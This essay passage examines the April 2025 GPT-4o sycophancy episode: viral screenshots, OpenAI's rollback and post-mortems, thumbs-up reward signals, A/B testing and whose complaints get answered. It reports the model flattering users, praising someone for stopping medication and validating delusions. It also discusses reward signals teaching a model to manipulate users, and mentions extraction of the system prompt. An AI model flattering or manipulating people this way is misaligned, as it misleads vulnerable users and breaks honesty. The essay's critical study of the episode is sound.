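Screenshots were an unusually good way to complain about this problem. Whiton's exchange fits on a phone, and readers needed no training or knowledge of reward signals or the Model Spec to see what was wrong with it. Anyone can judge whether "shit on a stick" deserves $30,000, whereas only someone who knows chemistry will notice if ChatGPT makes a mistake in organic chemistry.

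Other people could also check the result. The Reddit user with the joke business shared the prompt, and GPT-4o was the default model, so trying it took a minute and cost nothing. This matters because a single screenshot shows that ChatGPT can produce a reply but not how often it does. Suppose an embarrassing reply turns up once in 1,000 attempts. If 5,000 people try once each, the chance that at least one of them gets it is

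1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

and that person is the one who posts. Repetition is a much better guide. At the same rate, the chance that two particular people would both get the reply on their first attempt is one in a million, so if several strangers try a prompt and most of them succeed, the behavior must be common. Even then, people who get a sensible answer rarely post it. The Inc. reporter was unusual in publishing a result milder than the original.

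The same kind of test can also show improvement. Later in 2025, Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* covered a viral post in which a user told ChatGPT they planned to leave a job for a terrible business idea, and this time ChatGPT did not encourage them. When users later complained that the flattery was as bad as ever, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported five tests whose results did not match those complaints.

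A screenshot's main weakness is that it shows one message and one reply, without the earlier conversation, custom instructions or stored memories that may have shaped the reply. A user who has told ChatGPT to be wildly enthusiastic can post the result without mentioning the instruction. In the screenshot about the smartest people alive, ChatGPT based its verdict on "everything we've talked about" and mentioned the user's interest in Japanese kitchen knives. Another person who typed the same question could get a different answer because ChatGPT would not have the same history to draw on. OpenAI later said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases.

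Users argued about this at the time. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant answered criticism of the prophet example by pasting in a long defense written by ChatGPT. Other participants told him to stop filling the thread with generated spam. The defense contained a sound objection, that the thread "didn't show" the conversation leading up to the reply. The rest was not worth much, since it included claims about ChatGPT's new "sensitivity models", and ChatGPT had no access to information about how OpenAI had changed it.

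Screenshots are also easy to fake, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking the picture. This is a good reason for phrases like "they claim" in the BBC's report. Reporters had little time to check screenshots of the April update. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and withdrew the update from free users by Tuesday, so a reporter who found the medication post on Wednesday could no longer send the same message to the same model.

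Staged examples can still be evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. Whoever wrote the radio-signals message invented the patient, but if the screenshot is genuine, it shows how ChatGPT answered a message that gave every sign of someone in serious trouble. Safety testers also write in invented voices to see how a model responds, since it would be reckless to wait for a real patient. Staged examples can't establish that anyone was harmed, or how many people in that state were talking to ChatGPT that weekend. The people posting screenshots had no way to investigate either question, though OpenAI did.

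The method also works only on flattery that looks ridiculous. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, wrote that people were discussing sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and he expected more skillful flattery to come. If a chatbot agreed with people a little too often, in measured language, they would have nothing worth posting. DepthHour1669's friend may have been closer to that situation than Whiton was, since advice to leave a partner can be wrong without looking absurd.

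### What "annoying" answered

Many of the people complaining found the new personality tiresome or funny, and Altman's word "annoying" was a fair answer to them. Others wrote about danger and manipulation. The forum thread listed several of the top Reddit posts of the previous 12 hours, including "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" and "The new 4o is the most misaligned model ever released". The poster who said ChatGPT had accepted them as a prophet ended the post's title with "This is dangerous".

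Altman described the personality as too much, but with good parts worth keeping. That description fits the "BRO. YES." screenshot, but would be odd for a chatbot that congratulates a psychotic patient on stopping medication.

The dates partly excuse Altman. VentureBeat places the @AISafetyMemes post on Monday 28 April, after he had used the word, so he cannot have been dismissing that example. But the prophet posts were probably already online, because they appear at the top of the forum thread in which one participant wanted OpenAI to fix the problem "ASAP Monday morning" and warned about users who bond with a chatbot and believe its flattery. The medication example was circulating by the time Altman announced the rollback on Tuesday, yet he still promised only fixes to "model personality".

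In its statement that night, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up and went a little further, acknowledging that sycophantic replies can be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". But users feel distress when they notice that something is off, and the invented patient in the radio-signals message would presumably have felt encouraged. The statement did not mention medication or delusions. OpenAI declined to comment when the BBC asked about the Reddit user who described stopping medication.

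Users disagreed about whether an executive's posts were a proper answer. One Reddit user, quoted by Inc., liked that Altman talked about such things when other companies "just quietly change stuff". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, another thread on the developer forum, a user wrote that a "twitter post is not sufficient" and asked when people would get a real understanding of how the model changed from day to day.

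In practice the rollback dealt with both complaints, because it removed the version that had produced the jokes and the dangerous replies. That was probably what mattered to most users. It did less for anyone who had taken the chatbot's encouragement seriously between Thursday and Tuesday. None of Altman's posts advised people to reconsider what ChatGPT had told them in those days, and anyone who read only that the model had been annoying would have had little reason to do so.

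## What OpenAI changed and how it explained itself, April and May 2025

OpenAI released the April update without a list of changes, but within a week it had responded to complaints by rewriting the system prompt, restoring the previous model and publishing two explanations. It also sent the head of its Model Behavior team to answer questions on Reddit.

### A new prompt, then the old model

OpenAI began with the system prompt because it could change that quickly. The company did not publish ChatGPT's prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted it from the model before and after the change. Willison (2025) compared the two versions on his blog. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one replaced this with an instruction to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

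OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" line in the system message, which encouraged the model to copy the user's mood, did not cause the flattery. The line had looked like the cause because McLaughlin had just blamed a system message. Willison later added a correction noting OpenAI's confirmation and other observers' reports that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a temporary fix until OpenAI could replace the model. Parakhin had correctly argued on X that the flattery was in the model's weights.

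Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI decided by Sunday to drop the new version. On Monday the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters, and Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

Users could not decline either the update or the rollback. In the developer forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for a change log and a way to postpone updates, as Windows allows. Another member pointed out that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so nobody can keep an older version.

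### The fault as OpenAI described it

In its first explanation, on the night of 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it ordinarily used thumbs ratings to teach its models. Three days later, in the longer post, it described thumbs data as an additional reward signal introduced by this update. Both statements can be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs ratings in some other way, but it didn't explain the difference. Someone who read only the first post would have thought that OpenAI had relied too heavily on an existing signal, and wouldn't have known that the update added a new one.

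OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward alongside changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually, but the company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The weighted sum from the earlier example of the weak business plan shows how this can happen. The gushing reply scored 0.4 lower than the frank one on quality and 0.5 higher on how much users like it. It therefore wins when

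0.5*w*₂ > 0.4*w*₁, or *w*₂/*w*₁ > 0.8

As an invented example, suppose the ratio of the weights starts at 0.25 and each of three changes has the same effect as raising it by 0.2. Any one change brings the ratio to 0.45, and training still clearly favors the frank reply. All three bring it to 0.85, and training starts to favor the gushing reply. Three changes can therefore each look harmless and still cause trouble together. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but had no test for sycophancy.

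Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, tried to work out what the new signal was. The usual reward model learns from pairs of replies, one chosen by a person and one rejected. Thumbs ratings apply to single replies, so he inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict whether a user would press up or down. He argued that training on several rewards at once will always optimize the simplest one. He also quoted the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is the case with thumbs ratings, where a user who asks about their own business plan has pride at stake that a hired rater would not.

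OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't disclose how it weighted the training signals or what the primary one measured. The New York Times investigation later gave much the same explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This only modestly confirms OpenAI's account, because the newspaper's knowledge of the training also came from people at OpenAI.

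### How much the posts caused

OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback that weekend. The feedback could have been thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, messages to customer support or posts on X, and the company did not say how much each had counted. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users hated" the version, and they describe the decision to drop it immediately afterward. Their account establishes the order of events but not why OpenAI dropped the version.

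The posts may well have mattered a lot. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's usual measures had favored the new version in the A/B test. Unless people began behaving differently within two days of the release, the usage figures should still have looked good on Sunday. The most obvious new information that weekend was the public reaction.

However, a full release reaches far more people than a test, and their conversations may have revealed problems the test missed. Some employees had also disliked the version from the start and needed little persuading. Altman agreed on Friday, before most of the screenshots had spread, that it flattered people too much.

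The posts probably sped up the reversal, but nothing public shows that OpenAI would have kept the April update without them. Reddit users had also complained about the March version, which OpenAI left in place. But the April update brought both louder complaints and worse flattery, so comparing the two versions can't show which of these led OpenAI to reverse it. The usage figures from that Sunday and the staff's messages about them would be much better evidence, but OpenAI has published neither.

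Lambert was surprised by how many respected members of the AI community believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and had backed down only because of the reaction. He considered the flattery a simple error in training and testing. He had talked to leading people who train model behavior at AI laboratories, and he said that keeping users coming back "isn't remotely on their radar". That may be true of the people who do the training, but return visits were an important measure for Turley, who was in charge of the update. High retention could therefore help a flattering model get approved for launch even if nobody had set out to build one.

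Publicity had a clearer effect on the explanations. Willison (2025) found the content of the first post less notable than the fact that OpenAI put it on its news site. The chatbot's personality had become a big story, and several journalists had already contacted him about it. If few people had noticed the problem, OpenAI could have swapped the models silently and would have had little reason to publish an account of its mistakes.

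### Test users and public posters

OpenAI launched the new version because users in the A/B test had preferred it, and withdrew it at least partly because users posting on X and Reddit wanted it gone.

The posters may have been a loud minority. One of the most popular Reddit screenshots had 26,000 upvotes, about one for every 19,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Nobody measured how many other users disliked the new personality. The new version had won in A/B testing, which at least counts people who would never post.

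Some users liked the new version, or disliked the campaign against it. On the developer forum, one wrote that ChatGPT had given them better therapy than many human therapists, and that it offered people validation and kindness they got nowhere else. Another, who had put a lot of "soul" into his work with ChatGPT, objected to coders rewiring it to suit themselves. Lambert wondered whether the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and unsuitable only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the rollback took a better tool away from many people because of a fault that affected only some uses.

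The posters' best argument was that OpenAI should follow its own published Model Spec, which already prohibited this behavior. A favorable A/B test did not change that rule. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar point. He found it concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The Spec does let users ask for flattery, but only by explicit instruction, and choosing the nicer of two replies is not an explicit instruction.

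Short-term liking is also a poor guide to whether a reply helped. Goldman had asked ChatGPT for feedback on an outline, and it called her material "a game-changer" and praised her instincts. She admitted that this felt good, until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. A thumbs button records the initial pleasure and may well miss the later doubt. Daily return visits are not a much better measure, because people also return to things that are bad for them. Shear drew a stronger conclusion in a post that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes. He wrote that a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may learn to cheat on them, which does little damage, but a model rewarded on user metrics will learn to manipulate the users.

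A vote between two versions also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 users test the two versions. The flattering version is slightly better for 70 of them, worth +1 each, and slightly worse for 28, at −1 each. The remaining two act on its encouragement and stop taking a medicine they need, at −50 each. The flattering version wins by 70 votes to 30, but its total effect is 70 − 28 − 100 = −58. A small A/B test could easily include no one like the last two. The screenshots were a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, but they drew attention to replies that could do this kind of damage.

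Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's maxim that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the company has measured the wrong thing. The maxim fits this case well, but it would be risky as a general policy because any angry group can supply vivid anecdotes. The posters' case was strong because ChatGPT's replies broke a published rule and some were dangerous. Those would have been good reasons to withdraw the version even if only ten people had complained.

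### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". This was the March version, which OpenAI restored to keep its technical gains. It was more balanced than the April update, but Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering also covered it. eWeek reported that the problem seemed to stem from the March update.

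OpenAI's two posts give reasons why the April update was worse than the March version, but they don't explain why the March version was already too flattering. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery that Reddit users were complaining about weeks earlier.

Experts who spoke to Goldman doubted that sycophancy would be easy to fix. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, said that fully addressing it would probably require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Adler warned that trying to train flattery out of a model might instead teach it to avoid obvious flattery. Users would then have few clear examples to show in screenshots.

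One forum member was content and joked that ChatGPT was back to "a more balanced evaluation of my genius inventions". The rollback changed much less for people who had been relying on the chatbot's agreement since March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that for some of them the consequences through that spring and summer were devastating.

### Joanne Jang's session on Reddit

Hours after the rollback, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, answered questions in a Reddit "ask me anything" session. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that she called the flattery unintentional and acknowledged that OpenAI had made a mistake by giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up. She also said that a system prompt can shape tone but is too imprecise for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, so OpenAI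 was focusing more on training instead of relying on the prompt to fix the problem.

Jang said that some users had enjoyed the outgoing personality and its many emoji, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others had found it off-putting. A Reddit user called Responsible_Cow2236 asked whether people would get tools to shape how ChatGPT sounds. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*, Jang answered that OpenAI was working on a default that everyone might find palatable, though she called this "not feasible but we need to get somewhere". She said it was also working on a set of ready-made personalities, which she thought people would understand more easily than "30 sliders on traits".

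Sources disagree about what her most quoted remark, "we didn't bake in enough nuance", referred to. VentureBeat connects it with earlier efforts to stop the model from inventing facts, which had made it hedge compulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the affair by four former US government technologists, presents it as a comment on how OpenAI had used feedback from users. Only the second account makes the remark an admission about the April update, so it is weak evidence for the cause of the flattery.

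The session came closer to a hearing than anything else OpenAI offered that week, because ordinary users could question the person responsible for ChatGPT's manner and get answers with reasons. But Jang could choose which questions to answer, and the session benefited only people who were on Reddit and heard about it in time. She was also in the odd position of explaining the failure of a version that her own team had objected to before the launch, an objection that OpenAI's statement of the previous night had left out.

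### What critics made of the two explanations

The first post disappointed almost everyone who reviewed it. Willison called it "relatively thin", and Mowshowitz called it "paper thin" and thought OpenAI seemed to have learned little. VentureBeat quotes the artist @nearcyan, who asked the company to take more responsibility for its influence over "millions of real people". In the forum thread, a user who saw no accountability in the post suspected that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to flatter people so they would stay longer and eventually pay.

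The second post was far more specific:

| Subject | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much focus on short-term feedback | A new thumbs reward and other changes weakened the primary signal |
| Testers' doubts | No mention | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | A plan to expand testing | An admission that no launch test had tracked it |
| Possible harm | Discomfort and distress | Risks to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior |
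| Launch decision | No mention | "the wrong call" |

Willison was delighted with the post and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug". Lambert expected people to cite it as one of the best summaries of how a leading laboratory decides whether to release a model. Adler was glad that OpenAI said plainly that it ran no tests for sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, another former employee, also welcomed the post, but thought it was risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

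Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for the information and then described what was missing. OpenAI had promised to let bad behavior block a launch, which he accepted as a partial veto for the testers. But he found no statement that the company would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. He considered the use of those ratings the underlying fault, and a new test for sycophancy would not fix it. Other bad behavior that users happen to reward could get through in the same way.

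Mowshowitz also quoted the AI writer John Pressman, who thought the post lacked the detail to tell a slip in deployment from "a five alarm fire". Pressman considered this lack of knowledge a bigger problem than the flattery, at least for the time being. Mowshowitz disagreed about the launch, because he thought the missing test and the overruled testers were enough to judge the process as close to an emergency. He agreed that outsiders knew much less about how training had produced the flattery.

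Almost three months later, Georgetown Law noted in a brief that OpenAI had still published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details or independent verification. The brief's open questions included who had authorized the release, how the April update had scored on OpenAI's own safety measures, and how OpenAI had informed users that ChatGPT's replies might have fueled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had described those effects in its post of 2 May, which Altman shared on X, but a person who read neither could have gone on trusting the advice.

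## Whose complaints were amplified

The people whose complaints reached Altman in April 2025 were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. For a complaint to get a public answer, a user had to notice the flattery, see it as a fault, be willing to publish the conversation, and have an audience. Then a journalist or an OpenAI employee had to pick up the post, and someone with authority had to reply.

People drop out at every step, and the losses multiply:

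*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

Here *p*₁ is the share of affected users who notice the behavior, *p*₂ is the share of those who see it as a fault, and so on. As an invented example, suppose half of one group gets past each step, but only 40% of another. About 1 in 64 people in the first group gets an answer, compared with about 1 in 244 in the second, so a modest disadvantage at each step leaves the second group with about a quarter of the first group's chance.

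Nobody has measured all six shares for ChatGPT. There is decent evidence on how people notice flattery, who uses X and Reddit, and whom companies answer, but very little on who agrees to publish a conversation or which posts journalists choose.

### Noticing the flattery

Users often lack the knowledge needed to notice sycophancy, though the April update was so gushing that noticing it may sound easy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT detect sycophancy. They searched the forum for 73 words and phrases, such as "flattery" and "uncritical", and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users from July to December 2025. They read some of this material closely to find themes, then estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with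 it.

Some users spotted stock phrases, such as answers that kept opening with "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others tested ChatGPT on subjects they knew. One startup founder deliberately proposed weak business logic, and ChatGPT still supported it. People also gave the same prompt to the rival chatbots Claude and Gemini, or checked answers against a web search, a book or an older version of ChatGPT. One user noticed that the chatbot kept reversing itself, on topics from dental care to cars.

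Users can spot a stock phrase simply because it irritates them. The other methods require knowing the right answer, having a second source, or remembering earlier replies well. The founder could test ChatGPT by planting a flaw in a business plan because they could recognize one, but someone who asks about a plan because they can't judge it themselves can't run this test. Memory is also unreliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed the versions after May, which is close to the reverse of what happened if the user meant 2025.

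The study can't show how many people never noticed, because its search terms picked out people already discussing the subject. By July 2025 the press had also been explaining it to them for months. One person in the sample had been convinced that a project would succeed, apparently lost that confidence only when many others realized that ChatGPT was a people-pleaser, and might otherwise have carried on.

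During the outcry, the software developer Goedecke argued in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that engineers who knew AI well noticed and objected to GPT-4o's flattery because it was clumsy, and that the average user might well love the validation. He had no data, and he pointed out that only OpenAI knew how its users as a whole felt about the new personality. But his guess fits the A/B test, which the flattering version had won.

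### From noticing to posting

Many people who notice flattery don't mind it. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of the discussions in their sample expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10.0% positive ones. They matched words against a list with emotional labels, which is too crude a method for the half-point difference to mean anything, but the rough balance is more informative. One user, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. Another compared its manner to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy.

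Users who dislike the flattery often deal with it privately. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT less flattering. Other people learned to skip the compliments, moved to a competitor such as Grok, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", when a dissatisfied customer leaves, and "voice", when the customer complains. A user who writes a good custom instruction does neither, and OpenAI may never learn about the problem.

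The remaining users have to think the matter is worth a post. Dai and colleagues, whose study of r/ChatGPT showed the rise in posts about emotional support, note that people tend to share what is new or stirs strong feelings. Posts about programming and role-playing games became rarer as those uses became routine, although people may also have moved to specialized forums. A new and funny reply, such as one beginning "BRO. YES.", is probably more likely to be shared than yet another slightly too generous comment on a cover letter.

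Strong feeling can also make a subject look more common than it is. In 2025, posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about companionship each reached at least 3% of the forum's posts. Dai and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study of ChatGPT's usage data, which put companionship and social-emotional issues at 1.9% of messages. Posts and messages are different units, so the comparison is imprecise, but the figures suggest that people do post about some personal subjects. Still, writing about a bond with ChatGPT under a pseudonym is easier than publishing the conversation, which readers would need to check what ChatGPT wrote.

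Reddit also carries more criticism than praise. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 forums about chatbots between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to classify the posts that mentioned a single AI model, and found that 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. For OpenAI's models, the negative share rose from 27% to 46% over the period, while ChatGPT was gaining hundreds of millions of users.

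Over roughly the last two of those years, the negative share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%, so Reddit posts can also reflect approval. The OpenAI trend may reflect real disappointment among committed users, but it is a bad estimate of how many people are unhappy with ChatGPT, because contented users have little reason to post.

### Who uses X and Reddit

Many Americans who had used ChatGPT were on neither Reddit nor X. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a survey of 5,022 US adults between February and June 2025, a period that includes the April update. In the survey, 26% said they used Reddit and 21% said they used X. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2025, and 44% had in 2026.

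Age makes less difference than one might expect, because ChatGPT's users are young too:

| Age | Had ever used ChatGPT, 2025 | Used X daily, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 58% | 18% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 10% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 9% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 4% |

Both columns fall steeply with age. In a 2025 OpenAI study, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users who had reported their age, according to Quartz. Both columns exclude teenagers under 18 because the surveys covered only adults.

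The difference between men and women is much larger. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported that, among users whose names could be classified, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025. In early 2025, 15% of American men used X every day, compared with 6% of women. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, about 71% of daily X users in the US were men (15 ÷ 21). In 2026, 44% of men and 44% of women used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center data reported in EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge*. Pew also found that 23% of men and 14% of women used X that year.

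Education matters more on Reddit. About 40% of American college graduates used it in 2025, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high school education or less.

The widest gap may be in language, though the usage data is from a later date. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Altman's replies in April 2025 and the screenshots that the American and British press covered were in English. If a teacher in São Paulo had posted an equally absurd reply in Portuguese, someone would probably have had to translate it before it became news in San Francisco.

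Comparing posters with users by country is harder. OpenAI's growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, but its large 2025 study did not break down usage by country, as The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* noted. The surveys of X and Reddit cover only the United States.

Many people with accounts also post little. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of US Twitter users wrote 80% of American tweets. The Star's *Study* (2021) found that a quarter of users wrote 97%. If that was still true of X in 2025, about 5% of American adults (a quarter of 21%) wrote nearly everything Americans posted there. This group may not have the male majority seen among daily users, because the most active tweeters in 2019 were mostly women. The platform's owner, name and some of its users have since changed, so neither finding is a safe guide to April 2025.

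### What 0.02% does and doesn't prove

Dai and colleagues' sample contains posts from 89,346 accounts over three years. OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. The ratio is

89,346 ÷ 500,000,000 ≈ 0.00018

or about 0.02%. It gives a sense of how few people write posts, but it isn't the share of users who complained about flattery. The accounts posted over three years, while the 500 million used ChatGPT in a single week. Most of the posts were about other things, such as login problems or requests for help. The sample also leaves out deleted posts, posts with fewer than ten words or two comments, and everyone who only commented. That last group is large, since Noshin and colleagues found 54,014 people in just six months by including comments. People on X and in other forums are missing as well.

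Nor does a small share prove that posters are unrepresentative. Pollsters estimate the views of a whole country from a few thousand people. If the 89,346 accounts were a random sample of users, the margin of error for any yes-or-no question would be at most about

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 89,346) ≈ 0.0033

or a third of a percentage point. The size of the population hardly matters.

The trouble is that posters choose themselves. Suppose that 10% of users dislike the flattery, and that each of them is 20 times as likely to post about it as someone who is content. The share of posts that are complaints would then be

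(0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.69

A company relying on those posts would conclude that 69% of its users were unhappy when 90% were satisfied. Collecting ten times as many posts would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. OpenAI could correct for this by surveying a random sample of its users, but outsiders couldn't reach such a sample.

### Whom companies answer

The best evidence on whether a large audience helps people who complain comes from airlines. In February 2010 the filmmaker Kevin Smith, who had 1.6 million Twitter followers, complained that Southwest had removed him from a plane for being "too fat". Southwest answered in 16 minutes. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) tested whether less famous customers could expect the same.

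The study covered more than three million tweets sent to seven large US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. A program identified 173,662 new complaints by their wording, and a manual check of 8,700 found that about 84.5% were complaints. The airlines answered 46% overall, ranging from 36% at Southwest to 57% at American.

The researchers then compared customers with different numbers of followers, controlling for the airline, the day, the type of complaint, the language and how many other people had just complained. They report that the odds of a reply (the chance of a reply divided by the chance of none) rose by 5.5% for each 2.7-fold increase in followers, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. That figure probably understates the effect, because it comes from a probit model, whose coefficients don't convert directly into odds. The researchers also ran a logistic model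 as a check. Its coefficients do convert, and they give an increase of 9.2%.

A customer with 100,000 followers has 1,000 times as many as one with 100, or about 6.9 logarithmic units. By the logistic model, the odds of a reply are higher by a factor of

*e*^(0.0878 × 6.9) ≈ 1.83

If the less popular customer has the average 46% chance of a reply, the more popular one has about a 61% chance and waits about a fifth less time. An unknown customer still had a reasonable chance of a reply. Few of these complaints spread, as 95% received no retweets.

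Getting a reply often didn't help. Gunarathne and colleagues also surveyed 559 customers who had received at least two replies from an airline. By the end of the exchange, 53% felt worse and 20% felt better. Only 11% said the airline had solved their problem.

*Racial Bias in Customer Service*, a later study by the same group, examined more than 57,000 complaints to US airlines, using facial recognition software to classify customers' profile photos. Airlines replied to 49.5% of complaints from White customers, 50.1% from Asian customers and 44.8% from Black customers (Rui, 2024). Black customers were 12% less likely to get a reply than otherwise similar White customers, according to the University of Pittsburgh. The gap disappeared when no profile photo revealed the customer's race, which suggests that it came from the photos rather than the content of the complaints. The researchers recommended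 hiding the photos from staff.

The airline findings apply only partly to OpenAI. Airlines employed people to handle individual problems, such as a lost bag, and the researchers could count the complaints that got no answer. Altman replied to whatever he chose, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many complaints he saw. An airline agent who has to handle every message probably pays less attention to fame than an executive who mainly sees what other people have already shared. The effect of follower count could therefore be larger at OpenAI, but no comparable study of the company's replies seems to exist. The racial gap might be smaller, because Reddit users and many X users post without a photo of themselves.

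Which users get a reply also matters less at OpenAI than at an airline. A customer whom Southwest ignores doesn't get their lost bag back, but when OpenAI withdraws a flattering model, the change reaches everyone, including people whose posts got no reply. The complaints OpenAI picks still affect which problem it thinks it has.

Evidence on how journalists and staff find posts is mostly anecdotal. Delangue's repost helped get one Reddit user's complaint into VentureBeat, while Altman made his first concession in reply to a single sentence on X. OpenAI's leaders have also held several Q&A sessions on Reddit, the first apparently in 2024, according to Dai and colleagues. A person without followers has a better chance there, if they know about the session and write in a language the guests can read.

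### Can posters speak for everyone else?

Posters can help users who are unlike them. DepthHour1669 complained on behalf of a friend, and @signulll passed on a sister's message. The person who wrote the radio-signals prompt invented a patient who, in that condition, would be unlikely to post a critical screenshot. Posting was also free and required no lawyer or proof of injury.

The Twitter data offer some support for this defense. A few people wrote most of the tweets in 2019, but Pew found only modest differences between frequent and infrequent tweeters in many attitudes, so an unusual group can still hold ordinary opinions. People of different sexes, ages and incomes can also agree that a chatbot shouldn't congratulate someone for stopping medication.

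But nobody had asked the users being spoken for. In Noshin and colleagues' sample, the people who valued ChatGPT's validation included those dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or a lack of friends. Some credited it with helping them recognize abuse or get through autistic meltdowns, and some with saving their lives. Empty agreement is also riskiest for these people. A screenshot of a joke business plan can't show whether the colder chatbot an engineer demanded would protect them or take away something they needed.

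Whether posters can stand in for other users depends mostly on the fault. If an outsider can reproduce it in one message, it hardly matters that the person most at risk never posts:

| Fault | What someone else needs to show it |
|---|---|
| An inflated estimate of the user's IQ | One message |
| Praise for a hopeless business plan | One message, and a plan with an obvious flaw |
| Praise for stopping medication | One message in an invented voice |
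| Advice that changes with the slant of the question | Two separate chats |
| A verdict based on stored memories | The user's own account |
| Answers that feed health anxiety | Many chats, each of which may look harmless |
| Encouragement to withdraw from friends | Weeks of chats, and knowledge of the user's life |

The first three faults were well suited to public posts. Goedecke wrote that GPT-4o always told users who asked that their IQ was 130 or 135. Such tests work equally well no matter who runs them, so a young male engineer on X could run them on behalf of almost anyone.

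Screenshots don't work for contesting harm that depends on context they leave out. One user in Noshin and colleagues' sample, who had health anxiety, described asking ChatGPT for figures about illnesses. It gave them without question and then offered more, and the user kept spiraling. A screenshot of any one exchange might show a correct answer to a reasonable question, but it would leave out the repetition and the facts about the user that made the answers harmful. Another user described people drifting away from friends who tried to help them, while ChatGPT assured them that they were on the right path. To recognize the harm, a reader would need to know whether the friends were right.

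An outsider could try to imitate such a case by inventing a life and describing it consistently for weeks, so that ChatGPT had a history to remember. That takes much more effort than a joke, and few people would read the result. This was also impossible with the April update, which free users had for at most five days. Researchers can follow real users for longer, as OpenAI and MIT had done, but they need money, consent and time. Users themselves, and people close enough to see them change, were best placed to complain about the faults that took longest to appear.

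## People harmed in private and how their cases came to light

The people who seem to have been harmed most by ChatGPT agreeing with them, and the relatives who watched it happen, seldom complained in public. Some of these users were pleased with the chatbot or believed what it told them. Others would have had to publish conversations they had hidden from their families in order to complain, and some had died. Most of the serious cases now known came out months later, through journalists, public records and lawsuits.

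### Flattery as good service

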